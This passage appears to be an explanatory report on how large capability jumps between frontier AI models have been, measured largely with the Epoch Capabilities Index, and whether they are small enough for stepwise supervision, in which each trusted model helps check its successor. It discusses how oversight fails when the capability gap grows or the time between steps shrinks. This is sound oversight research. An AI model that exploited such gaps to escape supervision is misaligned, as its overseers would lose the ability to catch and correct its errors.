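# How Large Capability Jumps Between Frontier AI Models Have Been, and Whether They Suit Stepwise Supervision

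## What is a capability jump, and why does its size matter for supervising AI with AI?

A capability jump is an increase in what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do from one model to a later one. A more neutral term is *step*, the difference in measured capability between a model and the one it is compared with, usually its predecessor or the previous record holder. Most debate about steps concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability when they are released.

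The size of these jumps matters for safety plans in which each model, once people judge it trustworthy enough, helps them train, check and correct the next. These plans go by several names, but this report calls them all *stepwise supervision*. They assume that a supervisor can still follow what the next model does, which depends on how much more capable that model is and how soon it arrives.

### How developers make a frontier model

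Developers first pretrain a neural network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, using an algorithm that adjusts the strengths of the network's connections (its weights) to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the resulting base model in post-training. A large part of post-training is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. The reward can depend on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification.

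According to the same assessment, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when a model runs, and less from larger models alone. This shift produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A capability jump therefore doesn't require a larger model, since two models of quite different ability can share the same base model.

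Training is gradual even when product launches are not. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model partway through training, and a developer can test it like a finished model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes evaluations that run throughout training. A release is when people outside the company get access, which may be after the company's own staff start using the model. A generation is a model family that its developer marks with a new main version number, such as GPT-4 or GPT-5. The term has no fixed technical meaning. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, between those two, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 spans more than one release, each with many checkpoints.

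### Where the idea comes from

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to do what people intend. The usual training methods rely on people to judge a model's outputs, so these methods become less reliable when the outputs are too complex for people to judge.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way around this called iterated amplification. A human expert, H, splits a question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of X, the model in training, and combines the answers. X then trains to predict the answers of the whole team, H plus the copies, which is written Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X). At first X answers at random, so H does all the work and X learns only simple answers. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, X learns these too, and the process repeats.

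At each point the team is only "modestly smarter" than X alone, but X can still learn from it, even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one. The key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of X so that they outperform a single copy.

The evidence in 2018 was thin. Christiano and colleagues trained X on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks in this way.

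In this scheme, X imitates a teacher that is stronger than X, so X stays slightly below its teacher, and the training method itself keeps the two close in capability. Developers train today's frontier models differently. These models get much of their ability from pretraining data and from rewards for verifiably correct answers, and neither source keeps a model close to its supervisor in capability. We therefore have to measure whether the steps between frontier models are small.

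Later versions put more weight on checking. *Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight*, one of the schemes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), has the amplified team inspect the model whenever it changes. In March 2022, Jan Leike turned the training method into a research strategy on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. His "minimal viable product for alignment" is an AI system that is aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because people would judge its proposals, and judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it. Leike conceded that such a system may be close to one that speeds up AI research in general even more, in which case the tool used for safety work would also make the next step in capability arrive sooner.

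OpenAI made this its official plan in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) set the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which would run on vast amounts of computing power and "iteratively align superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The newsletter *AISN 14* explained that the first automated researcher could align a somewhat more capable system, which could then align one more capable still. OpenAI gave the project four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, but disbanded the team in May 2024. According to half a dozen sources in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), the team never received the promised computing power.

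OpenAI's interest in the idea outlasted the team. In September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" was a priority. In the same essay, he expects further capability jumps "of equal or larger magnitude" in the next few years if development stays on its current path. These two statements are in tension but don't contradict each other, because a large rise over several years can consist of many small steps or a few big ones.

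### One cycle, and two conditions

Suppose a developer has finished model N and is training model N+1. Its staff first test N, search for harmful behaviour, examine its internals as far as they can, and decide whether to trust it with checking work. If they do, copies of N read far more of N+1's output than people could, point out suspected errors and write new tests. People look into what N flags and decide whether N+1 passes. OpenAI reports that critiques written by AI have already helped people notice flaws in this way. If N+1 passes, it takes over N's job and helps to check N+2.

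Each hand-over passes trust down the chain, and may pass mistakes down too. If N overlooks a flaw in N+1, the supervisor of N+2 has that flaw. If each hand-over independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Halving every step makes twenty hand-overs, and each would then need a success rate of about 97.5% to keep that 60% chance. On these assumptions, smaller steps help only if halving a step cuts the risk of failure by about half or more. Real hand-overs are unlikely to be independent, since models from one developer may share blind spots. A hand-over can also fail because the training method changed, and OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

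The cycle works under two conditions.

The capability gap is how much stronger the supervised model is than the model or person supervising it. It has to be small enough for the supervisor to notice errors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, argues that supervision gets harder as this gap widens, especially when AI works at machine scale and speed. The gap does not have to be zero, because checking a proof takes less skill than finding it, and a supervising model has people and many copies of itself to help. Experiments on supervising stronger models can test how large a gap these advantages allow.

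There must also be enough time to do the work before the next step, and accelerating progress could leave too little. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research, that this will produce more and better AI systems, and that people will then have "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. Their strategy relies on approximate continuity, the assumption that general capability will not make large discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This assumption concerns the size of steps, and Shah and colleagues stress that they do not rely on any limit to how fast the steps come.

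How much time is enough depends on who does the work. Human researchers are slow and scarce, which is the main reason *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives for wanting AI to do safety research at all. If N can do a month of checking in a day, a short interval may be enough. But people can rely on this saving only as far as they have grounds for trusting N's work, and those grounds depend on the capability gap.

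To some extent a developer can trade one condition against the other. It can test and approve intermediate checkpoints, which makes each gap smaller, but every extra check takes time. It can also choose to wait longer between steps, though it may lose ground to competitors. Pachocki writes that confidence in safety has to constrain the scaling of AI systems, and that OpenAI will hold back further scaling where necessary.

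### Units for the size of a step

Capability has no natural unit. The simplest way to measure a jump between two models is the difference in their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. An index combines many benchmarks into one scale, with units chosen by its makers. Researchers also measure how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need, and express the jump as a multiple. Another method is to have judges compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which, and to measure the jump by the newer model's win rate. This win rate can be converted into a difference in Elo rating, the scale used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

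Trend-equivalent time, which can be calculated from any of these, is the time a step would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. The method comes from the study of older technologies, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains it with an example. A technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining two units a year. Five years later, a new design reaches 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the design arrived 95 years early.

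An invented example shows how far these units can diverge. Model N+1 comes out three months after model N, and testers record the following.

| Unit | Model N | Model N+1 | Size of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Capability index | 100 | 106 | 6 points |
| Task length at 50% success | 1 hour | 4 hours | fourfold |
| Blind comparison | wins 45% | wins 55% | about 35 Elo points |
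| Trend-equivalent time, if the index had been rising 12 points a year | | | 6 months |
| Trend-equivalent time, if task length had been doubling every 6 months | | | 12 months |

The new model's improvement can look small or large depending on which figures one reports. It gained five points on the benchmark and judges barely prefer it, but it also makes half as many errors and handles tasks four times as long. The benchmark score could not have risen by more than ten points however good the model was. This is a sign of approaching saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that a test no longer tells them apart. How often judges prefer the new model depends on what they ask, since both models do well on easy questions.

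The size of a jump in trend-equivalent time depends on both the measure chosen (six months or twelve, in the table) and the trend fitted to it, even though this unit looks like the fairest because it puts every measure on the same scale. AI Impacts ran into this problem with the size of Royal Navy warships between 1637 and 1876. The tonnage record contains eleven jumps worth between ten and a hundred years of progress if one assumes linear or exponential growth, but none worth more than ten years if one fits a hyperbola.

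For stepwise supervision, all these units are only indirect measures of whether N and the people working with it would catch the mistakes of N+1.

### Which model to compare with

The size of a step also depends on which model the new one is compared with. In the invented example, N+1 scores 106 on the index and its developer's previous model, N, scores 100, so the step is 6 points. If a competitor's model had already set a record of 104, the step from that record would be only 2 points. If the developer's staff had never finished checking N, and the strongest model they trusted as a supervisor was an older one that scored 91, the step from supervisor to N+1 would be 15 points.

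Comparing a new model with the developer's previous one shows what that company's customers gained. Comparing it with the previous record holder shows how fast the frontier moved, so that comparison is the right one for trends. Only the comparison with the strongest trusted supervisor bears directly on whether anyone can check the new model. A company that catches up with its rivals in one leap hardly moves the record, but it may still face a wide gap between its new model and its strongest trusted supervisor, because it can't use a competitor's model as a supervisor without first checking it.

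Public data cover the first two comparisons well and the last one badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about systems that companies use only internally. A developer with trusted checkpoints or unreleased models faces a smaller gap than its releases suggest, while one whose checking has fallen behind faces a larger gap. The gap equals the step from the predecessor if staff approve each model before the next one arrives, but if they are one model late, it is the sum of two steps, which in the example is 9 points plus 6.

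## How large are the steps between record-setting models on a common scale?

No single benchmark can measure the distance from GPT-3.5 to a model of late 2026, because tests on which the older model can earn a meaningful score are too easy for the newer one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that most benchmarks on which GPT-3 had achieved a meaningful score were close to saturation before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's o3 had reached 93% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and o4-mini 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Tests hard enough for the newest models can't distinguish between early ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, although the second was far more capable.

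A single test can also give a misleading picture of the gap between neighbouring models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, it scored 69.9% on the programming benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. On RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. Yet the blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, expects people to find Fable 5.2 no better for most purposes than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5.

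### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Its method comes from Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and resembles the statistics behind school tests that come in several versions. The score of model *m* on benchmark *b* depends on three numbers:

score(m, b) = σ(α<sub>b</sub> × (C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

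C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, so scores flatten near 0% and 100% and change fastest in between. The slope α is high if a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of the benchmark to passing most of it.

A small invented case shows how this links models that never took the same test. Benchmark E is easy and benchmark H is hard.

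| Model | Score on E | Score on H |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not tested | 73% |

Let E have difficulty 0 and slope 1. A scores 50% on E, so its capability is 0. B scores 88% on E, so its capability is 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. Suppose H also has slope 1. B scores 27% on H, which puts B one unit below H's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. C scores 73% on H, which puts C one unit above it, at 4. The steps from A to B and from B to C are both 2 units.

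But if H has a slope of 2, half the distance produces the same scores. H's difficulty is then 2.5 and C's capability is 3, so the second step is only half as long as the first. Both versions fit the four scores in the table perfectly. Further testing could show which is right. C would score 98% on E in the first version and 95% in the second, while A would score 5% on H in the first and under 1% in the second. The length of a step between two strong models therefore depends partly on small differences between very high or very low scores on other tests, where faulty questions and luck matter most.

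Real data contain many more links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, left out any model with three or fewer scores, and fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that reproduce the scores most closely. The fit used no release dates or training costs, so the steady rise of the best models over time is a finding, not an assumption.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Predicted scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty is raised by the same amount, or if the whole scale is stretched and the slopes are reduced to match. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model with 165 points is not 10% more capable than one with 150. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing differences in score with the gap between two familiar models, and they use the gap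 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### The record-setting models

The table below lists every model that had the highest score at its release, according to Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, which begin in 2023. Each step is the model's score minus the previous record.

| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.19 | 120.8–130.1 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.51 | 122.1–128.9 | 0.32 |
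| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.61 | 123.0–128.8 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 124.2–130.7 | 1.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.00 | fixed | 1.20 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.64 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 142.6–147.3 | 1.96 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.43 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.45 |
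| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | fixed | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.16 |
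| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.77 |

From o1-mini onwards, every record holder is a reasoning model. The median of the twelve steps between them is about 2.2 points, and the largest, from o1-mini to o1, is 6.0. The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini was larger, at 6.6. Those two steps, both in late 2024, make up more than a third of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Since then, no new record has exceeded the previous one by more than 3.2 points.

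The median step is roughly an eleventh of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI has measured gains of 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. At the faster rate, the median step is about eight weeks of progress. Epoch AI reported that when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. By that conversion, a median step would lengthen the time horizon by about a third.

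The steps are small partly because companies release so many models. GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more computing power on each answer, counts as a separate record with a step of 0.3. In *General capability*, a critique of AI measurement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) imagines a company that has one very strong model and can either release it whole or divide the gain into a hundred small upgrades. He uses the example to argue against ranking models by order, but it also applies to a median step. A company that releases twice as often will roughly halve its steps without changing the pace of its research. This makes the change more gradual for people outside the company, but it helps the people who have to check the strong model inside it only if they actually use the smaller upgrades as supervisors along the way.

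### How much the intervals allow one to conclude

Fifteen of the seventeen steps are smaller than the width of the 90% interval around the new model's score, or around its predecessor's where the new score is fixed. Only the steps to o1-mini and o1 are larger. Each interval describes the uncertainty in one model's score, while a step is the difference between two scores, so this comparison doesn't show that the other fifteen could be noise.

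Errors that two scores share can cancel when the scores are compared. If a benchmark contains faulty questions that hold back every strong model, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro both score too low, but the difference between them barely changes. The step between these two models is 3.2 points. Assuming that each score's interval is symmetrical, the 90% interval for the step runs from about −0.8 to 7.1 points if the errors in the two scores are independent, so GPT-5.5 Pro may not be better at all. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the interval narrows to about 1.4 to 5.0 points and the improvement is clear.

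Revisions of the index suggest that the correlation is substantial. Epoch AI estimates all scores together, so a new result for one model can change the scores of others. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* reported a score of 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro soon after its release. When Claude Fable 5 set a new record in June, ProPakistani reported 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 161 for Fable 5. By September, their scores were 161.7 and 162.5. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose by more than a median step in about four months, while the gap between the two models stayed at about one point. This is only one pair of models, and the early figures are rounded, but it is what we would expect if errors largely move together.

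Epoch AI could calculate an interval for the step between any two models. It already re-estimates the index on 500 randomly resampled versions of its data, so it would only need to compute the difference between the two models in each version. Until it does, a step of half a point or less is best treated as a tie. New records also tend to be somewhat overestimated, because a model with a lucky score is more likely to set one. Neither problem casts doubt on the sum of several steps. For example, the interval for GPT-5 Pro starts five points above the top of the interval for o1.

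### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6

Whole generations are much further apart than successive records. OpenAI launched GPT-3.5 in 2022, before Epoch AI's data begin, but the June 2023 version scores 112.95, and the first version of GPT-4 scores 13.2 points higher. The size of this gap is uncertain because scores vary between versions of the same model. Epoch AI puts the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 at 118.2 and the January 2024 version at 114.3. It puts the June 2023 update of GPT-4 at 121.9, over four points below the original. The gap is 9 points between the two June versions, and less than 4 between the November version of GPT-3.5 and the June version of GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out within months of each other, and OpenAI released no public model stronger than GPT-3.5 in between.

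GPT-5 scores 23.8 points higher than GPT-4, which came out almost 29 months earlier. Nine other models set records in between, three of them from companies other than OpenAI, so the record rose in ten steps. OpenAI's customers could follow most of these steps by using GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Someone who used only GPT-4o until GPT-5 replaced it experienced a single jump of more than 20 points.

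GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, is too recent for the table. Epoch AI's page on the model lists a score of 167, about 17 points above GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier, and about 4.5 above Claude Fable 5's score in the September data. The next table covers OpenAI's main models over this period, excluding the Pro versions, and Anthropic's Opus models over roughly the same months.

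| Model | Release | ECI | Step from the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.00 | |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 149.63 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 153.31 | 3.68 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 2.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 156.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 158.67 | 2.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | 161.06 | 2.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | about 167 | about 6 |
| | | | |
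| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 149.97 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 154.98 | 5.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | 155.93 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.73 | 1.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | 161.59 | 3.86 |

Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a step. Opus 4.6 sounds like a minor update, but it improved more on Opus 4.5 than Opus 5 did on Opus 4.8. In OpenAI's line, though, the largest step did come with a new main version number. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company with its own composite index, also puts Astra 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two indexes use different units and the match is a coincidence. Neither index takes speed into account. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

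Epoch AI has also compared generations without the index. Its analysts took benchmarks that were widely cited between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and others widely cited between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and counted the percentage points gained on each. Both generations made large gains, partly because the analysts looked for tests on which the earlier model had struggled, and Epoch AI itself calls the method naive. Where the original GPT-4 had no result, they used a later and usually better version, which understates the gain to GPT-5. They also compared time horizons, which grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The impression that GPT-4 was a revelation and GPT-5 an update reflects a real difference in how the gains arrived, but the total gains were of a similar order.

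### Steps within one company

The record table pools all companies, which makes the steps look smaller than they are within a single company. Gemini 3 Pro raised the record by 2.8 points but scored 7.2 points above Google's previous best model. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the record by 2.0 points and Google's own best by 8.4. Opus 4.6 set no record because GPT-5.2 Pro had already scored a fraction of a point higher.

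The same data give rough figures for the other two leading companies, counting only released models that beat all their maker's earlier ones. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's median step up from its previous best was 2.3 points, and its largest was 7.6, from GPT-4o to o1-mini. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's median step was 3.0 points, and its largest was 7.5, from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

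These figures are more relevant to stepwise supervision, though the strongest trusted supervisor may not be the previous release. If Anthropic had trusted no model newer than Opus 4.5 when it finished Opus 5, the supervisor would have been 11.6 points behind Opus 5, almost half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### How far training compute explains the steps

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It explains a good deal of the difference in ECI between models that are otherwise similar. Meta trained its three Llama 3.1 models on similar amounts of text, so their compute rises roughly in proportion to their size. The model with 8 billion parameters (weights) has an ECI of 115.4, the one with 70 billion has 125.5, and the one with 405 billion has 129.0. A roughly fiftyfold increase in compute therefore came with a gain of almost 14 points, about 10 of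 which separate the two smaller models.

More compute probably explains much of the early progress of the GPT series as well. OpenAI reported using about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train GPT-3, and Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4, over 60 times as many. OpenAI stopped publishing such figures with GPT-4, so every later comparison relies on outside estimates.

After GPT-4, scores no longer rise consistently with training compute. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced in February 2025 as its largest model yet, scored 137.6, which is 11 points above the original GPT-4 but 5 below o1, which was already on sale. GPT-5 followed five months later and scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that it had probably used less training compute. By Epoch's account, OpenAI had found that additional post-training on a smaller model gave more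 improvement for the money. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a cleaner comparison because they share a base model. The reasoning model R1 was released less than a month after DeepSeek-V3 and scored 6.6 points higher.

A change of method can produce a step of six points or more for little extra compute, and the developer then learns the size of the step by testing the model. This weakens one of the assumptions behind stepwise supervision, that a developer can choose the size of the next step in advance. If capability followed training compute, a developer could do so by choosing how much to spend on it.

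### Are all points worth the same?

The analysis so far treats a one-point gain at 115 as equal to a one-point gain at 160. Epoch AI says the scale is linear and that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

Lewis disputes the claim itself, arguing that the data can only put models in order and that the distances between them come from the choice of the logistic curve. He compares the index with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the test makers defined it that way. On the logistic curve, for example, a rise from 95% to 99% on a benchmark represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 84%. On the cumulative normal curve, another S-shaped curve common in statistics, the first gain is about a third smaller than the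 second. Lewis argues that such alternatives can fit benchmark results just as well.

He also concedes that the choice of curve matters little for the broad picture, and this seems right. With a different curve, the models would stay in the same order, and the gaps between successive records would still be small compared with the gaps between generations. But any precise ratio between distant parts of the scale depends on the curve, including the claim that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly twice the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

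Ho and colleagues also compared their capability scores with time horizons, which are measured separately, and found that equal steps in score corresponded to roughly equal multiples of task length. Capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. This supports the even spacing of the scale, provided that every doubling of task length represents the same gain in capability. Lewis doesn't accept that assumption either. He notes that the 50% time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that one update gained more than the whole history of AI before it, while on the ECI it gained five points. Few people would say that minutes describe the gain better, but the data don't rule it out.

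### Whether the choice of benchmarks favours what companies train for

The index sums up each model's capability in one number. Ho and colleagues know this is only an approximation and looked for places where it fails. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains more for programming and Google DeepMind more for images. Anthropic's steps will therefore look larger as Epoch AI adds more programming tests.

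A similar effect could inflate the steps of all companies. Since 2024, benchmark makers have concentrated on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are also skills that companies have trained their models in. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. He suspects that the index has shifted towards the strengths of reasoning models and that some of their measured gain comes from this change in tests, though he calls his evidence "far from conclusive". If he is right, comparisons of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with later generations are affected most, because those two models' positions are based largely on older tests. Comparisons between models released a few months apart are less affected, because those models have mostly been tested on the same benchmarks.

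Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which leads it to overestimate their models. To limit the effect of developers reporting only their best results, it runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. These measures can't correct for a company training its model on the kind of task the tests contain, because the model will do well whoever runs them.

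The measured gap between two models can depend on which tests an index includes. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its index twice within about a week, and the gap between the two leading models closed although neither had changed. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 before the revisions. The lead shrank to 57 to 55 after the company removed a saturated science test and added new tests. Both models scored 53 after it added tests of command-line work and office automation.

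## How large was the step to reasoning models in 2024 and 2025?

The two largest steps between record holders on the Epoch Capabilities Index were to o1-mini and then to o1. Both came in the last four months of 2024, after OpenAI changed how it trained its models. Together they raised the record by 12.7 points in six months, a gain that would probably have taken one to two years at the earlier pace.

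### What changed in training

Before 2024, developers had used reinforcement learning mostly with rewards based on human preferences. The new step was to apply it on a large scale to problems with checkable answers. A developer gives a pretrained model a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer. The model writes several attempts, each with a long chain of reasoning before the final answer. A program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes reasoning like that in the successful attempts more likely and reasoning like that in the failed ones less likely. Nobody has to read the reasoning, so the developer can repeat this as often as its computing power allows.

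OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, reports that the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one fails. OpenAI gave few details of the method, but more is known about DeepSeek's R1. According to *Reasoning Models*, a teaching page that summarises the research, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning. Later it trained the model on about 600,000 samples of reasoning and 200,000 of other kinds of text, and then used reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks. The rewards came from fixed rules for reasoning problems and from models of human preferences for general requests.

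Long chains of reasoning also let people improve a model's answers after training by giving it more computation for each question. The model can think for longer, or it can answer the same question many times and submit the most common answer. On a school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each and 83% by majority vote among 64 attempts. It reached 93% when a separate scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. A score therefore depends on both the model and the amount of computation it uses, and part of any measured step may come from the computation.

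### The scores at the time

Three tests featured in the announcements of these models. AIME is a 15-question exam for strong mathematics students at American high schools. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology. ARC-AGI-1, from the non-profit ARC Prize, is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. People find most of these puzzles easy.

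| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 50.6% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 73.3% | 18% |
| o1, results of September 2024 | 74.4% | 77.3% | – |
| o3, announced December 2024 | 96.7% | 87.7% | 75.7% or 87.5% |
| o3, released April 2025 | – | 83.3% | 41% or 53% |

OpenAI published the AIME and GPQA scores in the first three rows, all for single attempts. Its page also gives 12% for GPT-4o on AIME in the text. The AIME and GPQA scores for the announced o3 come from a news report, *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024), and the GPQA score for the released o3 comes from the technology site Beebom. ARC Prize ran the puzzle tests, and the paired scores are for lower and higher computing budgets.

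The size of the step depends heavily on the test. o1-preview covered about half the distance from GPT-4o to o1 on AIME and 85% of it on GPQA Diamond. On the ARC puzzles, the first reasoning models barely stood out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, and 18% for o1-preview, which took more than ten times as long. The smaller o1-mini scored only 9.5%, although the ECI places it 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

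The largest jump came three months later, on the ARC puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called o3's result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities", because the GPT models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. But several details make the jump look smaller.

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. For each puzzle, the lower score took six attempts at an estimated retail cost of $26, and the higher one took 1,024 attempts and cost $4,560. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5. Specialised systems had already scored much higher than the GPT models. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had scored 43% by having GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs per puzzle and testing them on the worked examples, and a large number of low-cost competition entries, combined, had reached 81% on another set of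 puzzles. The jump was therefore much larger for general-purpose models than for AI systems as a whole.

OpenAI never released that version of o3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different model. OpenAI had tuned it for use in products, had not trained it directly on the puzzles, and did not offer the same amount of computation per answer. It scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. On its high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a valid score. The news site The Decoder reported that the released o3 beat o1 by about 20 percent on this test. If that means percentage points on the medium setting, o1 scored about 33%. Scores for the models customers could use would then have risen quickly, from roughly 5% for GPT-4o to 33% for o1 and 53% for o3, but not in a single leap from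 5% to 88%.

### How many months of progress the step was worth

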